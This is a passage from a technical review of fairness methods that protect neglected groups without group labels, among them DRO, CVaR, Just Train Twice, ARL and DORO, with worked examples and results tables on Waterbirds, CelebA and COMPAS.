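users from that group. The developers then retrain on data from the current users, so a badly served group counts for less in the next model. Hashimoto and colleagues call the resulting spiral disparity amplification.

An imbalance between groups can grow even when the model starts out treating them equally. Suppose two equally large groups have the targets −1 and 1, the loss is squared, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay. ERM predicts 0, so both groups have a loss of 1 and keep about 37% of their users. Suppose one group then gains δ users by chance while the other loses δ. Of the extra users, δ/e remain in the next round. The model also moves slightly towards the larger group, which therefore keeps another 2δ/e users. The imbalance is now 3δ/e, or about 1.1δ. It keeps growing by roughly a tenth per round at first, and the model eventually settles on the larger group's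 target.

The general result is that a fair balance between equally large groups is unstable if lowering one group's loss raises another's and users react strongly enough to their losses. When the loss is the absolute difference, the balance is unstable however loyal the users are, because the best guess jumps to the larger group's target as soon as the group sizes differ.

DRO can break the cycle if it keeps the worst-case risk low enough in one round that no group's share falls below the assumed minimum, because the same guarantee then applies in the next round. The risk threshold depends on the retention function and the flow of new users, and Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to check in practice.

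The first test of this was a simulation with two groups and a linear classifier. One boundary worked well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone was no better than guessing for the other. Users left in proportion to their group's error rate. Under ERM, minority accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. Under DRO, it stayed at about 80%, and it was still 75% for a minority of 1%.

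In the second test, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and some in Standard American English. They varied the share of African-American English (10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%) and trained one system with ERM and one with DRO for each share. They then recruited 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker retyped ten tweets from one of the two dialects with the help of one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it.

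Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to estimate how satisfaction and retention depend on a dialect's share of the training data, then simulated what would happen over time. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction was 4.0 with DRO and 3.7 with ERM, and retention was 85% with DRO and 70% with ERM. DRO slightly lowered both figures for the majority, and minority users were then more satisfied than majority users. Comments from the workers suggest that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so the training loss didn't quite measure what users cared about.

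The workers' ratings are real, but the experiment did not include a real feedback loop, since nobody left a service and no system learned from the users who stayed. The workers were also retyping other people's tweets, so they may not have reacted as speakers of the dialect would. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the "minority" that DRO protects may not be a group that has suffered discrimination.

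Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, studied a different kind of feedback, in which people change their data in response to the model, as loan applicants might. They proved that repeated DRO training settles on a stable model if people's reactions are weak enough and the objective is smooth and curved enough. In a simulation with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, ERM settled on a model with 89% accuracy for the majority and 54% for the minority. DRO settled at 69% and 67%. This greatly narrowed the gap, but the majority lost 21 points while the minority gained 13, and overall accuracy fell from 83% to 68%. The theorem guarantees that retraining reaches a stable model but doesn't cover groups, so whether that model is fair has to be tested by experiment.

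### What if only right and wrong count?

A classifier's users usually care about its error rate, so zero-one loss is the natural choice, but the worst-case objective loses most of its usefulness with this loss. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of examples wrong and α is 10%. The worst tenth then contains all the mistakes and an equal number of correct answers, so CVaR is 50%. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in general, CVaR is the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%, so it doesn't depend on who suffers the errors.

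The table compares three hypothetical classifiers on a population that is 90% A and 10% B.

| Classifier | Error for A | Error for B | Overall error | CVaR (α = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Second | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Third | 6% | 6% | 6% | 60% |

The first two classifiers have the same CVaR, although one of them misclassifies half of B. The third has the highest CVaR, although its error on B is far lower than the first's. The bound holds in every row, since no group's error exceeds the CVaR. But minimising the CVaR is the same as minimising the overall error, which ERM already does.

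Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) had proved the corresponding result for chi-squared and similar sets in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* As long as the worst-case error is below 100%, a classifier with a lower overall error also has a lower worst-case error, and vice versa. For a chi-squared set of radius r, the worst case of an error rate e is e + √(r × e × (1 − e)), capped at 100%. With an error rate of 5%, a radius of 9 gives a worst case of about 70%. A radius of 81 gives 100% for any error rate above 1.2%, so the worst case can't distinguish between classifiers with error rates above that level.

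This happens because each example can be weighted separately. The worst-case distribution puts more weight on the examples the model got wrong, whether or not they have anything in common.

Developers train with a smoother surrogate for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, which also measures how confident a wrong answer was. With such a loss, CVaR does depend on how the losses are distributed, and DRO can choose a different model from ERM. Whether it does depends largely on how flexible the model is. Hu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, DRO with common surrogate losses still gives the classifier that is best for the original training distribution. Roughly speaking, such a model can choose the most probable label for each input separately, so there is no trade-off between groups for DRO to change.

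A limited model does have to compromise, and Hu and colleagues showed that a DRO solution is then also a stationary point of ordinary training with a loss that penalises large mistakes more severely. This can move the boundary towards a neglected group, as it did in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation with a linear model and the logistic loss, but it can just as well move the boundary towards outliers. Hu and colleagues tested linear models in 12 comparisons on standard datasets, and this form of DRO had a higher overall error than ERM in all of them. When they measured the error after an unfavourable shift in the proportions of known categories, DRO did better than ERM in only two of the 12.

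A more unusual approach is to randomize the classifier's predictions. In an example from Zhai and colleagues, five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them are right on any input. Any one of them alone has a CVaR of 100% at α = 10%. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, no input has more than a 20% chance of error, so CVaR falls to 20% while average accuracy stays at 90%.

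Zhai and colleagues train models one after another, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong, and then choose the probability of using each model so as to minimise CVaR. On four datasets, the combined models had a much lower CVaR than ERM for small values of α. But the lowest CVaR doesn't guarantee the lowest worst-group error. Random decisions are also a drawback, because a rejected credit card applicant could keep applying until they were accepted.

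### Narrower uncertainty sets

One possible remedy for too much freedom is to allow fewer distributions, which Hu and colleagues did by giving all examples in a category the same weight. In 11 of the same 12 comparisons, this gave a lower error than ERM after an unfavourable shift. On a dataset of printed capital letters, for instance, that error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the overall error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. But somebody has to supply the categories, so the method is close to group DRO and does little for groups that nobody has labelled.

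Duchi and colleagues found a restriction that needs no categories. They let the mix of inputs change, but not the relationship between inputs and labels. For example, a worst-case distribution can give more weight to people with a certain history, but not specifically to those among them for whom the prediction happened to be wrong. Training replaces each example's loss with the expected loss for its input, then minimises the CVaR of these expected losses.

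In the noisy θ example, suppose that some input distinguishes A from B, but the model still has to give everyone the same answer. The expected loss is then θ² + 0.25 for A and (1 − θ)² for B, and the unlucky members of A no longer stand out.

| Training method | θ | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| CVaR of individual losses | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| CVaR of expected losses | 0.375 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

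The last row is the solution that group DRO finds with labels.

The expected losses are hard to estimate because most inputs occur only once. If several annotators have labelled each example, their answers can be averaged. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with the input, so a high loss counts fully only if similar examples have high losses too. A constant controls the required smoothness. At one extreme the method becomes ERM, and at the other ordinary DRO.

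Duchi and colleagues tested the new method on simulated data with a noisy majority and a minority of 15%. Ordinary DRO concentrated on majority examples with a lot of noise. The new method stayed within 1.2 times the loss of an ideal model across a range of worst-group sizes, while ERM and ordinary DRO did substantially worse. With 50 input variables, it needed more than 1,000 examples to clearly beat both, and its theoretical guarantee weakens quickly as variables are added. They also report good results on unseen subpopulations when predicting word similarity, wine quality and reoffending.

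The method has two limitations. First, if the input completely determines the label, as it nearly does for clear photographs of birds, the expected loss equals the actual loss, and only the smoothness assumption still restricts the worst case. Second, the relationship between inputs and labels must be the same in every group. Duchi and colleagues doubt that this holds for predicting reoffending, where unrecorded factors such as income may differ between groups, and they offer a more cautious version that assumes a limit on the effect of such factors.

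A second dataset can also narrow the uncertainty set. In *Distributionally Robust Data Join*, Awasthi, Jung and Morgenstern (2023) consider a developer who has one dataset with labels and another with additional variables but no labels. Their uncertainty set contains only distributions that are close to both. If the additional variables include demographic information, the training objective can also penalise differences in performance between groups, even though no record contains both a person's group and their label.

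Li and colleagues kept the CVaR objective but changed the training method. They argue that a high loss is a poor guide to an example's importance, because some high-loss examples have no influence on the model's parameters. Their method computes the average gradient of the worst α of examples, which shows how the parameters should move to reduce their loss. It then weights every example by how closely its own gradient aligns with that average, giving zero weight to examples whose gradients point the other way. An easy example can receive a large weight if learning from it would help with the difficult ones.

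The table shows worst-group accuracy in the experiments, where α was the true share of the smallest group. Blind Pareto Fairness is an earlier method that doesn't need group labels. It gives more weight to examples with higher losses but keeps a minimum weight for every example.

| Dataset and task | Smallest group | Blind Pareto Fairness | Li and colleagues | Minimax training with group labels |
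|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult (income) | 4.8% | 76.9% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 2.7% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 9.5% | 56.4% | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 7.2% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.6% |

Li and colleagues' method scored within two points of the one that used group labels, and slightly beat it on COMPAS. The main comparison leaves out ordinary training (ERM), so it doesn't show how much any of these methods improved on it. On the income data, plain CVaR and chi-squared DRO had overall accuracies of 75% and 76%, roughly what a model would get by predicting a low income for everybody.

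In *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification*, Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) replaced reweighting with a method called SPECTRE. It summarises the training data by the averages of a collection of waves (sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs), taken separately for each label. The uncertainty set contains every distribution whose averages stay close to these. A distribution made up only of the model's mistakes would usually fall outside this set, so Hu and colleagues' objection doesn't apply, and SPECTRE can train directly on the error rate.

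Slow waves capture broad patterns, and fast ones capture fine detail and noise. In a small artificial example with a 10% minority, worst-group accuracy was 53% with only slow waves, 80% with a moderate range and 47% with very fast ones. Developers have to tune the frequency range and the permitted deviation, but they can do this without group labels by checking overall accuracy or the error on the worst class.

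Barrainkua and colleagues tested SPECTRE on US census data from 20 states, using it to predict employment and income. It had the highest average worst-group accuracy of all the methods they compared, including three that used group labels, and its results varied least between states. XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, had the best overall accuracy. Compared with XGBoost, SPECTRE's accuracy was up to 20–40% higher for the most vulnerable groups and 1–4% lower overall.

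On COMPAS, the best version of SPECTRE reached 59.0% for the worst racial group and plain logistic regression reached 59.5%, though both varied by several points between runs. To find out why SPECTRE did no better, Barrainkua and colleagues trained the underlying classifier on each racial group separately, a check that Słowik and Bottou recommend. It still did poorly on most groups, so a different uncertainty set could not have helped them much.

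## Can a model's own mistakes reveal the neglected groups?

CVaR and chi-squared DRO use no information about an example except its current loss. Other methods use a model's mistakes as clues to which groups are neglected. A network usually learns a shortcut before it learns the intended task, so its early mistakes are concentrated in groups where the shortcut fails.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for how concentrated neglected groups are among a model's mistakes. For example, a set of 1,000 bird photographs might include 950 with the usual background for the type of bird and 50 with the other one. A model that goes by the background 98% of the time misclassifies 2% of the first set, or 19 birds, and 98% of the second, or 49. The rare combinations of bird and background make up 5% of the data but 72% of the mistakes.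 If the model goes by the background only 90% of the time, their share of the mistakes falls to 32%, so a more biased first model is better at detecting them.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, built a simple procedure on this observation:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
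3. Make a new training set with several copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second model on the new set, again with ERM, and use only this one.

Developers have to choose the number of epochs and the number of copies. A first model that trains for too long fits almost every training example, which leaves the error set nearly empty. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and shorter or longer training gave worse results.

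Liu and colleagues then used the group labels, which the procedure itself had not seen, to check who was in the error set. Their figures for Waterbirds imply roughly this composition:

| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% |

The two rare combinations make up 46% of the error set, well short of the 72% in the idealised calculation. More than half of the set consists of waterbirds on water, for which the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that these birds end up there because waterbirds are scarce in the training data. Without the extra copies of these birds, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues instead swapped every example in the error set for a random one from the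 same group, accuracy hardly changed (86.0%). The procedure therefore seems to work as a rough form of group reweighting that depends on the mix of groups rather than the particular examples.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on the three standard datasets and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not. Its groups combine the label with a mention of one of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim or female. Learning from Failure, a related method, trains two models side by side.

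| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (with group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. It also lowered average accuracy, which fell from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. The gain was smallest on MultiNLI, where only 2.2% of the error set came from the worst group. On CivilComments, balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO, so the result there is little evidence that a model's errors can reveal neglected groups.

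CVaR also emphasises examples with high losses, but its results are much weaker. Liu and colleagues attribute this to CVaR choosing its examples afresh at every step. When they updated the error set of Just Train Twice during the second round of training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs but only 77.1% with updates every 10. Under CVaR, the share of emphasised examples that were waterbirds on land swung between 1% and 10%. This may be because examples drop out of the worst fraction as soon as the model begins to fit them, and the model then drifts back to the shortcut. The problem on CelebA was instead that CVaR's best setting emphasised too few examples to include more than 13% of the blond men, whereas the error set contained 95%.

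### Other ways of inferring groups

Learning from Failure, a method from 2020, makes its first model biased on purpose. The loss for each example is

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual logistic loss, this multiplies each example's influence on training by p^q. With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1. The model thus concentrates on whatever it already finds easy and mostly ignores the exceptions.

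A second model trains alongside the biased one, and each example's weight is the biased model's loss divided by the sum of both models' losses. If a waterbird on land has a loss of 3 under the biased model and 1 under the second, its weight is 0.75. A waterbird on water with losses of 0.05 and 0.45 has a weight of 0.1. Liu and colleagues argue that updating the two models in turn makes training less stable than identifying the examples to upweight once.

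Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses a trained model to divide the training data into environments, subsets in which a shortcut may hold to different degrees. It searches for the division under which the model's behaviour is least consistent. On Waterbirds, a good division would put the birds on their usual backgrounds in one environment and the rest in the other, where relying on the background would predict the wrong type of bird. A new model then trains on the inferred environments, with either a worst-case objective or a penalty for relying on patterns that differ between them. Garg and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA for EIIL, almost the same as for Just Train Twice.

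GEORGE finds groups without using the model's mistakes. It trains a model with ERM, clusters the examples by their internal representations (the lists of numbers from which the network computes its answers), and uses the clusters as groups for robust training. It can therefore find even a group on which the first model does well, provided that the network represents the group's members differently from other examples.

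According to Garg and colleagues, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. The gain was much larger on a set of handwritten digits whose colour matched their class in 99.5% of the training images. There, ERM got every member of the worst group wrong, while GEORGE reached 76.4%. Colour is probably far easier to separate into clusters than the gender of a person in a photograph.

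### A second model that assigns the weights

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, put a different restriction on which examples can get extra weight. In adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), a second model, the adversary, looks at each example's features and label and outputs a number f between 0 and 1. With n training examples, example i gets the weight

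1 + n × f_i / (sum of all f).

The main model trains to lower the weighted loss, the adversary trains to raise it, and the two take turns. If f is 1 for a tenth of the examples and 0 for the rest, those examples get a weight of 11 and the rest get a weight of 1, so no example drops out of training.

The adversary applies the same rule to every example, so it cannot choose examples one by one. In the experiments that rule was linear, meaning that it scores an example by a weighted sum of its features and label. The adversary can therefore single out a group such as "people with few years of education and a high income", but not a collection of unrelated cases that happen to have high losses. Lahoti and colleagues call a group computationally identifiable if some function in the chosen family picks out exactly its members. A more complex adversary can pick out finer groups, but it can also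 start to pick out individual outliers.

They tested ARL on three datasets that Li and colleagues also used: Adult (income), LSAC (the bar exam) and COMPAS (reoffending). They did not use race or sex for training or for choosing settings. They measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the AUC of the worst-off group, with groups based on race and sex.

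| Dataset | ERM | Chi-squared DRO | Weights inverse to known group size | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.679 | 0.658 |

ARL beat ERM by about 0.01 in worst-group AUC on Adult and LSAC and raised overall AUC on both, but did slightly worse than ERM on COMPAS. The largest gain was for Black women in the Adult data, the smallest group there, whose AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. White men gained almost nothing and had the lowest AUC after training with ARL (0.881).

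To explain the failure on COMPAS, Lahoti and colleagues checked whether a linear model could predict race and sex from the other features and the label. Its accuracy for race was 0.90 on Adult, 0.94 on LSAC and only 0.61 on COMPAS. This fits their explanation, but accuracy is a loose measure of how identifiable a group is, because a model that always predicted "white" would also score 0.90 on a sample that is 90% white. The accuracy for sex on LSAC was only 0.58. On Adult, some of the benefit came from correcting for the small share of people with high incomes (23% of the data) rather than from finding groups. The adversary gave high weights to all of these people, including those the model classified correctly.

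### Why every method needs an assumption

Each of these methods assumes something about what a neglected group is like. Some such assumption is necessary, because any classifier that makes at least one mistake has zero accuracy on the group made up of all its mistakes. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* to show that the problem has no general solution without group labels. They add that the groups people care about usually have some structure that a method can exploit.

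A similar argument applies to choosing between trained models. Suppose one model is right on 950 of 1,000 examples and another on 930. The first must get at least 20 examples right that the second gets wrong, and on a group made up of those examples, the first scores 100% and the second 0%. So no rule for choosing models without group labels can guarantee better worst-group accuracy than picking the model with the highest average accuracy. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) derive this in *DORO* from Hu and colleagues' theorem on zero-one loss.

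Developers usually avoid this problem by labelling the groups in a validation set, a smaller set of examples used to compare settings. Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues chose its number of epochs, number of copies and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They also tried choosing by average accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows the resulting worst-group test accuracy.

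| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

On CelebA, Just Train Twice falls from 81.1% to 40.6%, about the same as the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ERM. Its whole advantage on this dataset depends on the validation labels. The reason is not mysterious. With a single copy of each example, the method is identical to ERM, which is hard to beat on average accuracy, so selection by the average favours settings that do little for small groups. (Later papers repeat the 40.6% figure, sometimes next to an average accuracy of 88.0%. In the original paper, that average belongs to the model with 81.1%.)

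The validation set can be quite small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, as good as the full set of 1,199, while half as many gave 76.0%. A set of 119 contains only about 13 waterbirds on land, so classifying one of them differently changes that group's measured accuracy by almost eight points. On CelebA, 993 examples were enough. Relatively few examples therefore need labels, but as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, somebody still has to know which groups to label.

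### Results without any group labels

More recent methods are meant to work without group labels in the validation data too, so they need another way to choose between models. Jain and colleagues' version for this setting, AUTO-D3M, estimates how much each training example helps or harms the prediction for each validation example. It assumes that predictions for a neglected group depend on different training data from predictions for everyone else, and splits each class of validation examples along the main difference in these estimates. It then removes the training examples that most harm predictions for the parts with high losses, and retrains the model. By default it removes every example with a harmful net effect, so developers don't have to tune the number removed.

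Garg and colleagues build the groups into the model by splitting each class after a first round of training. Examples the model got right go into an "easy" branch, and those it got wrong go into a "hard" branch. Training continues with a separate output for each branch, and the branches can split again. To compare settings and decide when to stop splitting, they use the lowest validation accuracy among the four groups created by the first split. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond hair contained 73% of the blond men. The match was far from perfect, since the hard branch for dark hair also contained 29% of the dark-haired women.

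*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) sorts the training photographs into clusters with an existing image model, teaches an image generator to imitate each cluster, and generates extra pictures of the rare clusters. It also generates a validation set with the same number of images for each cluster (or set of near-identical clusters) and retrains only the last layer of the network on it. Most of the improvement comes from this retraining. On CelebA, the extra training pictures alone raised worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 49.8%, while the artificial validation set alone raised it to as much as 82.6%.

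| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | None | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Garg and colleagues | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| SAGE | None | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |

The best methods without labels are now within about three points of group DRO on both datasets. The figures come from different papers, so small differences mean little. Jain and colleagues, for example, measured only 63.6% for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds when they ran it themselves with validation labels.

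A more basic reason for caution is that Waterbirds and CelebA each have one prominent shortcut, which researchers have known about for years. A method that never reads group labels can still benefit from that knowledge through its design. Luo and colleagues, for instance, took their classifier's training settings from Sagawa and colleagues, who had group labels. Garg and colleagues also tested their method on handwritten digits where the neglected group was a rare digit, the 8, with no background or colour to mislead the model, and worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, against 93.9% for ERM. They note that their method depends on the neglected group being hard to learn, because otherwise the model makes few mistakes on it and the hard branch fails to isolate it.

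### Mislabelled examples look like a neglected group

The main objection to learning from a model's mistakes is that some of them come from wrong labels. If a photograph of a landbird is labeled "waterbird", a good model will give it a high loss, and a better model will give it an even higher one.

Suppose 5% of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples are wrong at random. The model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.05 for these 50 examples, which is a logistic loss of 3.0. Another 50 examples are correctly labelled members of a neglected group, and for them the probability is 0.3 and the loss is 1.2. For the remaining 900, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. With α = 10%, the worst tenth consists of the mislabelled examples and the neglected group. The table shows each part's share of the total weight.

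| Method | Mislabelled (5%) | Neglected group (5%) | Everyone else (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Chi-squared, radius 9 | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| Chi-squared, radius 81 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under CVaR, the label errors get half of the weight and account for 71% of the loss that training minimizes. Under chi-squared DRO, they get about two thirds of the weight even with the smaller radius of 9. With the radius of 81 from Hashimoto and colleagues' formula, the neglected group gets no weight, because the uncertainty set then includes a distribution made up entirely of label errors. Just Train Twice would not do much better, since half of its error set would be mislabelled.

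ARL should be less vulnerable to label errors, because its linear adversary can't pick out errors scattered at random. Lahoti and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in the Adult data and comparing ARL with chi-squared DRO at α = 0.2. Both got worse as errors increased, but they performed about equally well while less than 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond 20%, DRO's performance dropped sharply, so restricting the adversary helped most when errors were very common.

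### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in real data. On COMPAS, both CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. They then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, and repeated both steps until 1,000 of the 5,049 examples were gone. On the remaining data, both DRO methods were stable and accurate. When 20% of the remaining labels were flipped at random, ERM got only slightly worse, but the DRO methods became unstable again. The label-flipping result is stronger evidence than the removal result, which is harder to interpret because removing high-loss examples takes out people whose outcomes are hard to predict along with recording errors.

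Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), first sets aside the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each training batch, then applies CVaR or chi-squared DRO to the rest. An example set aside in one round can return in a later one. In the example above, ε = 5% would remove exactly the 50 label errors. The worst tenth of the remaining 950 would then contain the whole neglected group and 45 ordinary examples, so the group would get 53% of the weight.

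The table gives worst-group accuracy in the main experiments. Zhai and colleagues used four overlapping groups for COMPAS and 16 for each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

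DORO improved on the corresponding DRO method in every case. The gain was clearest for CVaR on CelebA, where average accuracy also rose from 82.8% to 92.9%. DORO beat ERM on COMPAS by less than half a point, and several of the other differences were within the margin of error.

These results again depend on validation labels. Zhai and colleagues also tried choosing CelebA models without those labels, using average accuracy, CVaR or the DORO objective. Worst-group accuracy for CVaR with DORO fell from 72.2% to between 39.8% and 45.4%, and ERM did at least as well under all three selection methods.

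A filter that removes high-loss examples can also remove the people whom DRO is supposed to protect. If the 1,000 examples above had no label errors, the highest 5% of losses would belong to the neglected group, and DORO would discard its members. CelebA comes close to this case, because blond men make up 0.85% of the training set and the best settings for DORO discarded 0.5% or 1% of the examples at each step. ERM misclassifies about half of the blond men, so many of them have high losses. In the experiments, worst-group accuracy rose with ε to a peak at 0.5% and then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that 0.5% is close to the true rate of errors in CelebA, but the same pattern could arise if larger values of ε began to remove too many blond men.

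Zhai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve this ambiguity from the losses alone, using an example like this one. Suppose one model has a loss of 0 on 95% of the data and 4 on the other 5%, while a second model has a loss of 1 on everything. If the 5% are real people, the CVaR at α = 10% is 2 for the first model and 1 for the second, so the second is better. If the 5% are recording errors, the CVaR without them is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, so the first is better. The training data look the same in both cases, so any method that always picks the right model in one case picks the wrong one in the other.

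*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also criticizes the DORO algorithm because there is no proof that it converges and because its filter can fail even on the simple task of estimating an average from contaminated data.

### Partial and noisy group labels

Even a few group labels help to distinguish a neglected group from a collection of errors. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes one method, Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses a small labelled set to train a model that predicts group membership, then runs group DRO with the predicted groups. The predictions will contain mistakes, as do many official records of race or disability. Group DRO controls the error for the group as labelled, so what it guarantees for the real group depends on the kind of labelling mistake.

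Suppose a group has 100 members, but the record of who belongs to it misses 10 of them and includes 10 outsiders instead. If a classifier is wrong for 5% of the recorded group, it makes 5 mistakes on those 100 people. In the worst case, all 5 mistakes are on real members and the classifier is also wrong about the 10 missing members, so the real group's error rate is at most 15%. In general, the upper limit is the number of mistakes on the recorded group plus the number of missing members, divided by the size of the real group.

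For small groups, including outsiders can do as much damage as missing members. If the record includes all 100 members but also 2% of the other 9,900 people, about two thirds of the 298 people in it are outsiders. A 5% error rate on the recorded group then means about 15 mistakes. These could all fall on real members, so the guarantee is again only that their error rate is at most 15%. Group DRO would also put about two thirds of the group's weight on people who don't belong to it.

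The guarantee improves if the mistakes in the record are random and their rate is known. Suppose the outsiders in the record are typical of the rest of the population, on whom the classifier's error is 2%. The recorded group's 5% error is then an average over one third real members and two thirds outsiders, so the real members' error is about 11%. This correction triples any sampling error in the 5%, so it is reliable only with enough data.

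## Why does reweighting often fail in large neural networks, and what makes it work?

Reweighting and group DRO change how much each training mistake counts, so they have little effect on a model that makes none. Many neural networks make almost none because they are overparameterised, meaning they are large enough to fit every training example almost perfectly. In the θ example, a flexible model that can tell the groups apart has zero loss on both, and q_A × 0 + q_B × 0 is zero for any weights. The model is therefore optimal for ERM, every reweighting and group DRO. Each example's gradient is also zero, so further training doesn't change the model, whatever the weights.

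However, a large network can fit its training data in many ways, and these solutions make different predictions on new examples. One might recognise waterbirds by their shape. Another might rely on the water in the background and memorise the few waterbirds photographed on land. Both have zero training loss, but only the first will work for new waterbirds on land. Reweighting could still help if it affected which solution training finds.

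### Why different weights can lead to the same model

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under certain conditions, reweighting methods do not improve on ERM. The proof covers any method that repeatedly lowers a weighted average of the training losses, whether the weights stay fixed or change during training. This includes ERM itself, weighting by inverse group size and most forms of DRO.

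The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step adds some multiple of every example's input to the parameters. Reweighting the examples changes only these multiples, so the parameters always equal their starting values plus some linear combination of the inputs. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one such combination fits all the targets. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero from the same starting values therefore produces the same final parameters.

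Two examples and three parameters are enough to see this. Suppose that the input (1, 1, 0) has the target 1 and the input (0, 1, 1) has the target 0. Starting from zero, training can only reach parameters of the form

a(1, 1, 0) + b(0, 1, 1) = (a, a + b, b).

The predictions are 2a + b and a + 2b, which match the targets only if a = 2/3 and b = −1/3. Giving the second example 100 times more weight makes the model fit it sooner, but the final parameters are still (2/3, 1/3, −1/3). The parameters (1, 0, 0) also fit both examples, but training can't reach them from zero, although it would stay there if it started there. The final parameters depend on the examples and the starting point, but not on the weights.

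Zhai and colleagues checked this with a 784-parameter linear model and six images of handwritten digits (five 0s and one 1). ERM, inverse-frequency weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They then extended the theorem to very wide, fully connected networks, whose parameters move so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. As the width grows, the difference between the reweighted network's predictions and the ERM network's shrinks to zero.

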